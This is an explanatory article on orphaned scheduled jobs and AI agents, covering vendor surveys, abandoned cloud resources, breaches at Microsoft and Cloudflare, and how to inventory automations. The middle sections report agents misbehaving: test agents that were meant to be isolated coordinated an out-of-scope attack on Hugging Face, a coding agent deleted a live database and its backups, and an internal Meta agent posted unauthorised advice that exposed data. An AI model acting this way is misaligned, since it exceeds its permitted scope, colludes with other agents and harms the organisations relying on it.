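# Orphaned and forgotten automations: keeping scheduled jobs and AI agents tied to a responsible person

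## What an orphaned automation is

An orphaned automation is software that can still act on its own inside an organisation, although no current member of staff both knows about it and is responsible for it. Most organisations run many automations. One copies files to a backup disk every night, another enters website orders into the accounts, and a newer kind uses AI to write and send messages to customers. When the people who set them up resign, change departments or lose interest, the software keeps running with the same access to company systems. Scheduled jobs have caused this problem for decades, but a forgotten AI agent is harder to notice and can do more.

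### Triggers, credentials and agents

An automation is any job, integration or agent that acts without a person starting each run. An integration is a standing link that passes data between two programs. A trigger is whatever starts a run, such as a clock time, an incoming email or a change in a database. Some automations have a webhook, a web address that starts a run whenever another computer sends a request to it. People want triggers because they need no attention once they are set up, but this also means an automation can keep running after everyone has forgotten about it.

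An automation also needs a credential (a password, key or token) to access the systems it works on. If the credential belongs to a person, the automation acts under that person's name and with that person's rights. An automation can instead use a service account, which belongs to a piece of software. Ohio University's *Service Account Management* describes these accounts as serving applications, services and scheduled tasks, with no individual user attached.

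Credentials are a large part of why automations keep running after their creators leave. When an employee leaves, the IT department typically disables the person's badge, email and directory account. But an agent often has its own keys or tokens. According to NHIMG's *Ghost agents expose a runtime governance gap in AI identity*, from an industry site, other systems check those keys separately, so they keep working after the creator's accounts are disabled.

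An AI agent is an automation in which a language model chooses the steps and calls other software to carry them out, whereas a programmer writes every step of an ordinary script beforehand. The boundary is blurry, and definitions differ. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* defines agents by their pursuit of complex goals with limited direct supervision, while *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) places them on a sliding scale of autonomy. A nightly job that uses a language model to tidy a report's wording is near the bottom of such a scale, well below a program that can access a mailbox and is told to "keep our renewals on track".

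### Orphaned, dormant and unsanctioned

People who deal with stray automations often run three conditions together. An orphaned automation has nobody who answers for it. A dormant one has not run for some stated period, though it still could. An unsanctioned one is in use without the IT department's knowledge or approval. Each can occur without the others:

- A hospital's IT department approved a job that copies appointment data to a reporting system every night. The technician who looked after it retired and nobody took it over. The job is orphaned, but it runs daily and has all its paperwork.
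- An accountant has an approved job that gathers figures for the tax return each April. By October it has not run for six months, so it counts as dormant under most rules. The accountant knows exactly what it does.
- A marketing manager has connected the company's web form to a spreadsheet through a free online service. She uses the link every day and repairs it herself. The IT department has never heard of it.

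Dormancy is the easiest of these to measure and the easiest to misread. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) covers a report by Arrakis Security, a vendor, which measured the time since each agent's last recorded run and used 60 days as one of its thresholds. Agents that run only once every three months would look dormant for about a month of each cycle, even while working as their owners intended. Dormant agents can also be unsafe. About a quarter of those in the vendor's sample had a webhook that outsiders could use to start them, and an agent started this way has all its old access.

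The unsanctioned kind is usually called shadow IT. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines it in its 2023 guidance, *Shadow IT*, as unknown assets that people use for business purposes. The NCSC stresses that shadow IT is rarely malicious, and that staff mostly use it to get a task done when their existing tools fall short. The NCSC has since warned about "shadow AI", which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* describes as a form of shadow IT in which people use AI outside an organisation's approved systems.

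Each case needs a different response. The marketing manager's link needs a risk assessment and a conversation with her, the hospital's job needs a new person or an end date, and the accountant's job needs only a look at the calendar. But one condition often leads to another. *Orphaned and Unsanctioned AI Agents* (2026), from Obsidian Security, a company that sells software for finding such agents, points out that an unsanctioned agent becomes an orphan when its builder leaves, and that the leaving procedure won't flag it because it was never on any list.

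Software makers tend to define orphans more narrowly, by the state of an account. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* defines an orphaned flow (an automation in Power Automate) as one that no longer has a valid owner. Microsoft calls AI agents "ownerless" when their creators have left the organisation. *AI Agents* includes a search query that security teams can use to look for agents whose owners' accounts are disabled or gone. A computer can apply a test like this to thousands of automations in minutes. But an automation passes as long as its named owner still has a working account, even if that person has forgotten it.

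### How an automation loses its person

The most familiar way an automation becomes orphaned is that its creator leaves. SC Media's commentary *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* lists the questions a departure should raise: whether the employee created any agents, whether they are still running, whether they should be, and whether anyone else knows they exist. Companies have long had a routine for collecting laptops and closing accounts, but few employees keep a list of the automations they have built, so the manager may have nothing to work from on the employee's last day.

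A creator can also change roles within the company. This case gets less attention, probably because the account stays open and the person still answers email. When Microsoft introduced a way to reassign flows in Power Automate, it mentioned owners who switch teams as well as owners who leave.

Sometimes the creator stays in the same job and forgets the automation. This often happens with trials, when someone builds an agent for a pilot project, the project loses priority, and nobody removes the agent, a pattern that Obsidian Security also describes. Less typically, the person never knew about the automation, because agents can create scheduled jobs themselves. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that the session that created such a job may end seconds later. The agent also has no manager or teammates who might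 inherit the job, as a human creator would.

In an invented example of the second route, a sales analyst at a software company builds an agent that a schedule triggers every Monday morning. It reads the customer database, finds contracts that are about to end, and emails each customer a renewal quote. Its credential is the analyst's own login, so it can read what she can read and its emails go out in her name. It works well, and after a month she stops checking it. Then she moves to the purchasing team.

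On the following Monday the agent runs as usual. The analyst knows about it, but renewals are no longer her job. Her successor is responsible for renewals but doesn't know the agent exists, and the quotes seem to come from "the system". The agent is an orphan because no one both knows about it and is responsible for it, even though its creator still works at the company. A search for disabled owners would miss it because her account is still active, and a search for dormant agents would miss it because it runs every week.

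Her login creates another problem. Agents can inherit the permissions of whoever launches them, including privileges that person has gathered over years, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), which covers a survey by the vendor Delinea. If the purchasing team gives the analyst access to supplier contracts and nobody removes her old rights, the renewal agent may end up with wider access than it had when she was looking after it.

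### What changes when the forgotten job is an agent

Suppose the analyst had written a script instead, and six months later an administrator renames the database column that holds each customer's agreed price. The script requests the old column name, gets an error and stops. No quotes go out, a customer or a salesperson complains, and someone looks for the cause. The failure is a nuisance, but the company learns from it that the script exists.

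The agent receives the same error. Because its goal is to send renewal quotes, the language model may list the available columns, pick the one marked "list price" and carry on. Customers with a negotiated discount then get quotes without it, while Monday's run looks normal from the outside.

Microsoft's guidance on orphaned flows describes the older pattern, in which flows can fail if they use connections tied to the departed owner's account. Obsidian Security describes the opposite outcome for agents, claiming that their embedded credentials often stay valid after the creator's account closes. Both can be true, since the result depends on whose credential the automation holds, but Obsidian has a product to sell and has published no measurement to support "often". Neither outcome applies to the renewal example, because the analyst's account never closes.

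A script stops when a step becomes impossible, but it carries on when a step has merely become foolish. *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a Lawfare podcast interview with the Harvard law professor, describes two Amazon booksellers whose prices followed simple rules. One seller apparently undercut the other by 1%, and the other charged about 30% more than the first. Each round of changes multiplied the price by roughly 0.99 × 1.3, or 1.29. At that rate a $20 book passes $2 million after about 46 rounds, and an observer did find a used copy on sale for about $2.4 million. Neither script hit an error, because every step was still possible. Fewer steps are impossible for an agent, so it is less likely to be stopped by an error.

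There is evidence that agents look for other routes. Help Net Security describes agents choosing tools and taking steps that nobody anticipated when approving their access, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts them with older software whose scope is usually predictable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a more extreme case, a hacking evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security, one agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, so the case doesn't show how often an office agent would work around a missing column, but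 it does make it hard to assume that a blocked agent will simply stop.

The language model beneath an agent can also change. When a supplier withdraws an old model, the supplier or an administrator connects the agent to a newer one and leaves its instructions the same. If the analyst wrote "offer good customers the usual discount", the new model may count different customers as good. She would probably have spotted the difference in the first batch of quotes. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, a column by an author at a compliance-software vendor, describes a hypothetical lending agent that is replaced by a better model after 18 months. Two years later, a lawyer asks why the agent turned down an applicant. To answer, the lender needs to know which model and which instructions were in use on the day of the decision.

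Many agents also keep a memory between runs. The test agents in *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, ran continuously with persistent storage and could modify their own state. For the renewal agent, memory might be a file of notes on past customers, including a special price that the analyst agreed to once and never meant to repeat. The notes accumulate unread and may contain personal data that the company has promised to delete.

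Finally, each run of an AI agent costs money, because suppliers charge for the text that a model reads and writes. A nightly script costs next to nothing, but an agent stuck in a loop can run up a bill. The bill is one of the few signs of a forgotten agent that regularly reaches a person, though it helps only if it shows each agent's charges separately. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* passes on one practitioner's advice to give every agent its own key, so that a company can tell which one is causing the charges.

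### Zittrain's warning

The Lawfare interview also contains an early statement of this concern. Zittrain, who had just published "We Need to Control AI Agents Now" in the Atlantic, named three qualities that distinguish agents from chatbots, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. An agent can work out its own plan from a general goal, and it can act on the world outside the chat window. It can also be "set-it-and-forget-it", meaning that it can keep running without further effort from the person who launched it, who "might be long gone".

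Zittrain reasons that most online services need a regular payment, which makes the customer stay in touch and leaves a trail back to them if something goes wrong. Someone who buys ten years of computing in advance removes that check. He imagined a person with a grudge paying $500 for a bot to harass an enemy wherever the enemy's name appeared online, and the bot continuing long after its owner had forgotten the quarrel. He added that nobody keeps an inventory of where people have installed AI models, who installed them or what they expected. In the same conversation, abandoned agents were compared to space junk, which nobody is responsible for clearing up.

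He proposed two remedies for this in particular. The first was that an agent should pause after a certain number of steps until a human restarts it, much as internet routers discard a packet of data after a fixed number of hops so that a misdirected packet cannot circulate forever. The second was to give agents something like a licence plate, which would let the authorities reach the responsible person without revealing that person's identity to everyone.

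In 2024 these were thought experiments, and Zittrain and colleagues cited no case of an abandoned AI agent doing harm. Zittrain was also mainly worried about the open internet, where a victim may be unable to find the machine, let alone switch it off. A company can more easily find and stop an agent because it controls the database and the login. But the payment checkpoint is weak there too, because the renewal agent's costs come out of a departmental budget and the analyst never has to decide whether to keep paying.

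*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, takes the idea to its extreme. It describes a fictional technical standard from 2035 for agents that exist on a blockchain and continue after their owners die, lose their keys or abandon the agents. The paper proposes rules for passing these agents on to human heirs and describes attempts to defeat them. The strongest attack found against a requirement that owners be human was a synthetic human posing as the owner.

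## How common forgotten automations are and what they have done

Nobody appears to have published a direct count of orphaned automations. A researcher would have to trace a responsible person for every automation in an organisation, and few organisations keep records that would allow this. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) looked at one organisation's cloud resources (the servers, databases and storage it rents from Amazon) and found that staff didn't use the standard owner and team labels at all. Where organisations do record an owner, people enter the name by hand, and it goes out of date unless somebody keeps correcting it. Gilat and colleagues work for a security vendor, Sola Security, so they have an interest in the problem, but it is probably familiar to anyone who has used an old asset register.

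The available figures therefore count things that resemble orphaned automations. One vendor has counted AI agents that have stopped running, and several surveys have asked security staff about agents they didn't know they had. The research on older systems is better. It covers web addresses and storage that organisations gave up while other systems still pointed to them.

### Idle agents

Arrakis Security, the vendor whose report Help Net Security covered, examined thousands of AI agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days.

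These numbers come from machine records, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. But the sample is limited to agents belonging to customers of one security company, which benefits if idle agents look alarming. The article also doesn't give the number of customers, and a few large firms that let their staff build hundreds of test agents could account for much of the total.

Some dormant agents are simply waiting for their next scheduled run, but quarterly schedules, under which an agent looks dormant for about one month in three, can explain only a small part of the 76%. If quarterly schedules are spread evenly over the calendar, then for every quarterly agent that looks dormant on a given day, about two others have run within the past 60 days. Only 24% of the agents had run that recently. Even if all of those were quarterly agents, their dormant counterparts would make up about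 12% of the sample, which leaves roughly 64% to explain. (The assumption is generous to nobody in particular. Quarterly jobs tend to bunch together after the end of a quarter, so a measurement in the wrong month could catch nearly all of them idle.)

The 180-day figure is a better measure of forgotten agents because it excludes working quarterly agents. It still includes some that run once a year, like the accountant's tax job, and some that wait for a rare event such as a product recall. Others are probably trials that somebody built, tested twice and left switched on. Abandoned trials seem the most likely explanation for most of the 44%, but run times alone can't confirm this.

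Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, gives a simpler reason why nobody removes idle agents, which is that "in most companies nobody owns it". He may well be right, but his company measured when agents ran, not who was responsible for them. The orphaned share could be higher or lower than the idle share, because idle agents can have attentive owners and busy ones, like the sales analyst's renewal agent, can be orphans.

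The figures on access are more useful for judging risk. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents. If that share holds for the 60-day group, roughly 19% of all enabled agents were both idle and open to outsiders. Across the whole sample, 22.9% had some kind of unsecured trigger. Being open to outsiders and having an unsecured trigger are not exactly the same thing, but idle agents look about as exposed as the others, and nobody is likely to be watching when an idle one starts.

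Arrakis also found that 19% of agents held keys that never expire, stored in the agents' own settings, so neglect alone would not end their access. Seventy percent of the agents connected to at least one service that Arrakis classes as sensitive, such as cloud storage. Arrakis recorded at least one "exposure" for 82% of agents, but that category is too broad to help a manager decide which ones to look at first.

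### What security staff report

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding agents and controlling their access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's analysts handled the results.

In the past year, 82% of respondents had discovered AI agents they didn't know about, and 41% had done so several times. Yet 68% said they were highly confident that they could see the agents in their organisation. The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting tools (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%).

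The Alliance announced this as 82% of enterprises having unknown agents in their environments, but respondents were reporting agents they had already found. Some of those organisations might have no unknown agents left, and some that found none might not have looked. The figure shows that such discoveries are common, but not how many agents are still unknown. Unknown agents are also often not orphans. The marketing manager's web-form link, for example, would have counted as a discovery when the IT department first heard of it.

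Survey answers are more reliable when respondents describe their own procedures. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retire agents fully, while 59% said they clearly document what each agent is for. Companies seem to have put more effort into setting agents up than into retiring them, as one would expect with a technology that most of them adopted recently.

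About 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The Alliance lists the results as data exposure (61%), disruption (43%) and financial loss (35%). These shares probably refer only to respondents who had incidents, in which case about 40% of the full sample reported exposed data. Nobody reported an incident without material harm. Since most security teams deal with many minor events, this suggests that respondents counted only those that caused material harm.

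A survey of security staff can't show how many agents an organisation has or what share of them is orphaned. Respondents can report only incidents they know about, and they answer from memory. People who volunteer for a survey on agent security may also be more worried about it than their peers, or have had more incidents. The largest gap is that none of the published figures separate incidents caused by forgotten agents from those caused by agents in daily use, so the incidents behind the 65% figure could all have involved agents with attentive owners.

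Results also vary a good deal between surveys. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, paid for by the vendor Zenity, 47% reported an agent-related incident in the past year, which is 18 points lower. Differences in who answered and how the question was worded could easily produce a gap of that size, so neither number is a sound basis for a budget.

A third survey by the Alliance, with 228 respondents in January 2026, deals more directly with responsibility. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that when an agent does something unintended, 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25% the developers and 18% the business side. Another 15% of respondents were unsure. The survey also found that 31% said their organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, which made the renewal agent so hard to spot. So for a fair number of agents, responsibility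 is already unclear while the person who built them still works there.

### Web addresses that outlived their purpose

Researchers have measured the leftovers of older systems more carefully. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an organisation stops renting a cloud resource but leaves behind a reference to it. For example, a university might run a conference website on a rented server. An administrator gives the site a university address by adding an entry to the domain name system, the internet's address book. After the conference, the university stops renting the server, but nobody deletes the entry. If an outsider gains control of whatever the entry points to, visitors to the genuine university address see the outsider's content.

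Such an entry isn't an automation, because it does nothing by itself, but it results from the same kind of neglect. Somebody stopped using something, removed the visible part and left a working connection behind.

Earlier studies had counted entries that were open to this abuse, and one found more than 700,000, but none had shown that anyone exploited them. Frieß and colleagues looked for real cases. They started with domains belonging to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites, and found every address under those domains that pointed to a cloud service. They counted about 1.5 million addresses in January 2020 and about 3.1 million three years later. They sampled the pages at these addresses every week and compared the samples over time.

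The team spotted likely hijacks when unrelated organisations' addresses went silent for a time, then returned with almost identical content. A changed page alone was weak evidence, since organisations often redesign their sites. One early batch showed similar "under maintenance" notices in several languages, with thousands of hidden pages behind them. The team inspected such clusters by hand, turned their common features into search patterns, and discarded any pattern that also matched harmless sites. They notified more than 300 organisations, which confirmed the hijacks.

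Over three years, researchers found 20,904 hijacks. That is about 0.7% of the addresses they were monitoring by the end, most of which had never been abandoned. But 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had at least one hijacked address. One organisation had more than 100. A large company has thousands of addresses, and forgetting just one can lead to a hijack. The same is probably true of automations, so a company with 5,000 of them can keep track of nearly all of them and still have dozens of orphans.

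It can take a long time for anyone to notice a hijack. Owners corrected many within 15 days, but more than a third lasted over 65 days, and some lasted more than a year. Frieß and colleagues counted from the first malicious page they recorded to the day the owner fixed the address entry. An orphaned automation inside a company's own systems is much harder to see than these pages, which were public and carried the organisation's name the whole time.

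About 75% of the malicious pages served search-engine spam, much of it exploiting the reputation of established domains to promote gambling sites. The researchers estimated this share by examining 100 pages by hand and matching the rest by keyword. They also found fraudulent security certificates and stolen cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in.

Their total is almost certainly too low, because they could only detect hijackers who published something recognisable. They would have missed an intruder who copied a few cookies and left the page blank. Their claim that the problem was growing is hard to judge, because the number of simultaneous hijacks rose from late 2021 into 2023, but their list of monitored addresses was growing too.

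### Software that kept calling

*8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look*, by the security company watchTowr, describes a search for abandoned storage buckets that began in November 2024. A bucket is a named folder on Amazon's storage service, and many software makers use one to distribute updates. The researchers looked for buckets that had apparently belonged to governments, large companies, technology firms and major open-source projects. They took control of about 150 that nobody held any longer and recorded every request for a file. The requests came largely from automated systems.

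The buckets received more than 8 million requests in about two months, an average of around 900 a day each, although the traffic was surely uneven. The requests asked for software updates, ready-to-run programs, virtual machine images and configuration files for remote-access equipment. Some came from the networks of NASA, banks, military organisations, and government bodies in countries including the UK, Poland and Australia. Whoever held the buckets could have answered each request with a tampered file. watchTowr sent nothing harmful, and Amazon later took over the buckets so that nobody else could claim them.

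In one case, computers were still checking a bucket that had apparently distributed an antivirus maker's updates for Linux servers. watchTowr recognised the standard update tool from the way the requests were labelled. Somebody had set those servers to fetch updates on a schedule, and they kept requesting them after the maker had moved its files or stopped supplying them. watchTowr considered this sloppy rather than catastrophic, but it is the closest example in either study to a fully forgotten automation, with a trigger, a task and apparently nobody reading the result.

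Schneier on Security's *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* presumes that the projects behind the software don't realise the buckets are gone. Each case may therefore involve two lapses, with the maker abandoning the bucket without finding out what still depended on it, and the user's organisation not noticing that its software's requests for files were failing.

The count is of requests, and one badly configured server can send thousands of them. Some requests will have come from search engines or from people who clicked an old link. The researchers also chose buckets whose names looked interesting, so their result should not be extrapolated to the whole internet. watchTowr also sells a product that looks for this kind of weakness. Even if nine in ten requests are discounted, 800,000 remain.

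### Microsoft's old test application

Two breaches from the winter of 2023–24 show what happens when a determined intruder finds something forgotten inside a company, which neither study does. Both descriptions come from the companies that were breached.

Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January 2024 that a group of Russian state hackers had been taking emails from its staff. The group first broke in during late November 2023, through an account in an old test environment that was protected only by a password. Microsoft noticed about seven weeks later, on 12 January.

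Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains how hackers got from a test environment into the company's real corporate environment. The test environment contained an old test application, registered so that software could sign in to other Microsoft systems without a person present. The application still had high-level access to the corporate environment, and the hackers used it to give themselves access to employees' mailboxes.

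Microsoft calls both the account and the application "legacy", but it doesn't give their age or say whether anybody was still responsible for them. It is fairly safe to infer that the application was forgotten, because it is hard to imagine anyone knowing that a test tool had access to the whole company's email and deciding to leave it that way. Microsoft later advised other companies to look closely at privileges held by unknown accounts or accounts no longer in use. It added that if the same team set up the environment today, its current rules would require the second login check. Apparently nobody had gone back to apply those rules to the older environment.

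The hackers took emails and attachments from what Microsoft described as a very small percentage of accounts, including those of senior leaders and people in the security and legal departments. In January the company had no evidence that anyone had reached its source code, but in March Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to enter, or try to enter, source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained passwords or similar secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, so the company began warning those customers. It had still found no sign that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft runs for customers.

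### Cloudflare's four credentials

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a shorter and better documented failure. In October 2023 intruders broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and stole thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that when Cloudflare replaced them, it missed one access token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed that nothing used those four.

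One of the service accounts connected Cloudflare to Smartsheet, an online planning tool, and had administrator rights over Cloudflare's bug database. The access token let another outside tool connect remotely. Together they were enough to give an outsider administrator access.

The intruders began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta theft. Over the following week or so they opened 202 pages of the internal wiki and 36 bug tickets, mostly on subjects such as password resets and remote access. They also copied 76 of nearly 12,000 source code repositories. Cloudflare couldn't establish whether the copies had left its server, so it assumed they had. On 23 November the intruders added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. An automatic alert went off two minutes later, and staff disabled the account 35 minutes after that. The last trace of the intruders dates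 from the next morning.

The intruders got no customer data, and Cloudflare describes the operational impact as extremely limited, but the clean-up was the top priority for much of its engineering staff for over a month. The company replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruders, and restarted every machine in its global network. It also sent equipment from an unopened data centre in Brazil back to the manufacturers for inspection, although the intruders had failed to get into the data centre. The breach followed from Cloudflare's failure to replace four credentials in October, which would have taken very little time.

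TechTarget reported that it was unclear why staff thought nothing used the credentials, and it had no answer from Cloudflare when it published. The most likely explanation is an out-of-date list or a colleague's mistaken recollection. Even if staff had been right, that would have been a poor reason to leave the credentials active, because a thief can use a credential whether or not its rightful user needs it. Cancelling an unused credential breaks nothing, so staff should have cancelled the ones they thought were unused first.

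In its account, Cloudflare doesn't say how long staff had held this belief. The 27 days are only the time between the theft and the first attempt to use what was stolen. For both companies, the public record includes the exact date of the break-in but no information about when people lost track of what made it possible.

### The missing case of a forgotten AI agent

As of late 2026, there seems to be no well-sourced public case of an AI agent doing damage after its creator had left or moved on. Articles on the subject use examples that are invented or involve older kinds of software.

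One possible reason for the lack of a case is that most companies started using agents recently, and many of the people who built them are still in the same job. Another is that companies publish few incident reports, and those tend to concentrate on what the agent did and may not record whether it had a current owner. Still, several vendors sell software for finding orphaned agents and would gain from publicising a real disaster. None of them appears to have a good example, which is mild evidence that serious cases are rare so far, or that nobody has recognised them.

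Agents in active use have caused damage. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* covers an account by Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS. According to Crane, a coding agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it came across a credential that didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by itself and deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The renewal agent might improvise in a similar way when a database column is renamed. Crane found out quickly because his company was using the agent at the time.

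The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes how an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted an answer to the company forum without permission, and another employee followed its advice. For almost two hours, employees could access sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, and a spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data.

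In both cases, the person who had started the agent could say what they had asked it to do, so neither is a forgotten automation. The cases support only the narrower claim that an agent with broad access can do serious harm in seconds or minutes. For now, we can only reason about how much worse the harm would be with nobody around.

### Which harms have good evidence

**Intrusion** has by far the best evidence. Microsoft and Cloudflare both published detailed accounts against their own interest, and Frieß and colleagues documented thousands of smaller cases that the affected organisations could check. In all of them, an outsider used access that the forgotten item still had. Old software and AI agents differ least in this harm, because a stolen key works the same way whatever it once belonged to. The Arrakis figures on open triggers and permanent keys show that the conditions for intrusion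 exist for agents, although no public breach has yet involved an orphaned one.

Forgotten automations can also take **wrong actions**, doing something harmful that nobody intended. The best-known example is the trading firm Knight Capital, where disused code began sending orders in 2012. There is little other evidence of this happening with automations that nobody owned. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, but it is unclear whether those agents were forgotten. The case for worrying about agents here rests mainly on incidents like those at PocketOS and Meta, and on the reasonable assumption that the same behaviour would go on for longer if nobody saw the results.

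There is hardly any evidence on how much **money forgotten automations waste**. The IT Brew article on retiring agents mentions runaway charges but gives no measured loss. The survey figure of 35% reporting financial losses covers every kind of agent incident, so it doesn't isolate losses from forgotten agents. Most agents in Arrakis's sample were idle, and idle agents incur no model charges, so any waste must come from the minority that run often and produce output nobody reads.

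Ordinary software can cost very little to run. watchTowr paid a little over $400 for storage, traffic and logging across all 150 buckets, and that covered 8 million requests.

The last of the four harms is **silent failure**, where an automation stops doing something useful and nobody notices. It may be the most common of the four, and it is the hardest to document because the person who would have reported it is missing. Outages caused by expired credentials are a partial exception, since people tend to notice them. watchTowr's logs contain examples of silent failure. Each automatic update request came from software that kept checking on schedule after its regular update source had vanished, in some cases years earlier.

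Deleting an agent can also cause a silent failure. The Help Net Security column on retired agents gives a hypothetical example in which an agent keeps a customer record up to date and a separate renewal system reads that record every Monday. Somebody deletes the agent because it seems to do nothing important, and weeks later a customer receives a quote based on old information. There is no data on how often this happens. The column adds that the agent's credentials can stay on the permissions list for months after it has vanished from the inventory, which leaves access that an intruder could use.

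## Finding every automation and agent in an organisation

Cloudflare left four stolen credentials active because its staff were wrong about what was in use. An inventory protects against this kind of mistake by listing every automation with its purpose, access, trigger and responsible people. Few organisations have a complete one, so somebody has to compile it from the traces that automations leave. Every automation has to be triggered, sign in to something and run on a machine, and one that uses a language model also costs money. Most of this is recorded, but in different systems managed by different departments.

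### Where automations leave traces

Schedules are the easiest place to begin. Linux servers have a scheduler called cron, Windows has Task Scheduler, and many databases and cloud services have their own. Their lists include jobs that rarely run, so they are the best source for finding something like the accountant's April tax job. But they leave out automations with other triggers, such as an arriving email. Each list also covers only one machine, so jobs on a forgotten server will be missed. On Linux, every user account can have a private schedule, which an administrator who checks only the system-wide one will miss. An entry may give little more than a time and the name of a script, so someone still has to read the script to learn what it does.

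Automation platforms such as Power Automate and Zapier let people build automations without programming. A company account normally includes a console where an administrator can see what staff have built. Large organisations tend to have several such consoles. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a sales team that builds agents in Salesforce, a data team that uses Databricks and developers who use Amazon Bedrock, each with a separate record. If someone signed up for a free service on their own, as the marketing manager did for her web form, the company has no console for it.

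Sign-in logs can reveal all of these, because an automation usually has to present its credential before it can access a company system, whatever triggers it. The logs in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, have a filter for AI agents, but it finds only those with one of Microsoft's special agent identities. Microsoft says that when a developer asks an AI coding assistant to build an agent, the assistant often registers an ordinary application instead, and it supplies instructions to paste into the assistant's settings to prevent this. Microsoft also warns that blocking all agent identities may push teams towards less transparent alternatives.

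The renewal agent would get past the filter too, because it signs in as the sales analyst. Its timing might reveal it, since few people sign in at exactly seven o'clock every Monday, even when they are on holiday.

Logs also cover only a limited period. IT Brew's *Boo! Beware the ghost admin!* mentions that Google can identify service accounts that have gone unused for 90 days. If the accountant's tax job had its own service account, that account would look unused for about nine months of every year. To catch yearly jobs, an organisation needs more than a year of logs, so it has to start saving them well in advance.

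Staff also let outside services into company systems, often by clicking "Allow". When an employee connects an AI note-taker to a calendar, for instance, the calendar's provider gives it a token and records who agreed to what. An administrator can usually list these permissions, and the list often includes tools that the IT department didn't know about. The number of entries is a poor guide to the number of automations, though, because an employee who connects Zapier to her mailbox once can build forty automations on that connection, and they will all appear as one entry. A permission can also stay on the list for years after the automation has gone. Tools that an employee connected by pasting in a password or key aren't on the list.

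Bills for model use are a good way to find agents that run often, if each agent has its own API key. They don't show ordinary scripts, idle agents or agents covered by a flat monthly subscription. The finance department can find some of those subscriptions by searching expense claims and card statements for the names of AI suppliers.

Network equipment can record which outside addresses the company's computers contact. A server that contacts a model supplier at 2:15 every night is probably running an automation, even if nobody has found its schedule. Microsoft's Agent 365, a product for managing agents, includes network controls that cover agents on employees' own devices, and Microsoft (2026) claims that they can help identify unapproved AI use. But encryption usually hides the content of the traffic, so the record shows that a computer contacted the supplier but not why. Akamai claims in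 *Shadow AI Detection* that conventional network filters also miss AI use inside a web browser, though it has a reason to stress this because it sells a browser-based alternative. An agent running on its supplier's own computers may create no traffic on the company's network.

The remaining method is to ask people, which is slow but can find automations that no log records. It is better to ask which reports, messages or files turn up without anyone sending them, and what would stop working if the person's account closed tomorrow, than to ask "Do you run any automations?" Many people wouldn't call a spreadsheet link an automation. Asking what turns up unsent could expose the renewal agent even if the analyst had forgotten it, because her successor has noticed that quotes come from "the system".

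Asking staff about their automations misses people who have left, and those who expect trouble may not answer. Akamai argues that blanket bans on AI drive staff to personal devices, where the company can't see what they're doing, and the NCSC considers shadow IT rarely malicious. An organisation that wants honest answers should therefore promise beforehand not to punish anyone who owns up. It should also check the answers against the other sources, because mistaken staff beliefs misled Cloudflare.

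### Why no single list is enough

In another invented case, a recruiter has used her personal AI subscription to set up an agent that searches public profiles every morning and emails a shortlist to her private address. She once gave it descriptions of several unadvertised jobs. The agent uses no company credentials, it runs on its supplier's computers, and she pays for it herself, so it doesn't appear in any of the company's consoles, logs or bills.

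Personal accounts are common. Akamai's *What is Shadow AI?* cites the company's 2025 report, in which nearly 90% of logins to AI services used either a personal account or a company account without single sign-on (one company login that covers many services). This figure isn't about agents, and most of the logins were probably people using chatbots. But some consumer chatbots can now run tasks on a schedule, so the same accounts can hold automations.

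The table shows where a search in October would find the recruiter's agent and the earlier examples.

| Automation | Where the search would find it | Where it would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's nightly copy of appointment data | Scheduled jobs; sign-in logs | Model bills; conversations with staff, if only the retired technician knew about it |
| The accountant's April tax job | Scheduled jobs; the accountant | The last 90 days of sign-in logs; model bills |
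| The marketing manager's web-form link | Permissions for outside apps, if the spreadsheet is in a company account; the manager | Scheduled jobs; model bills; company platforms |
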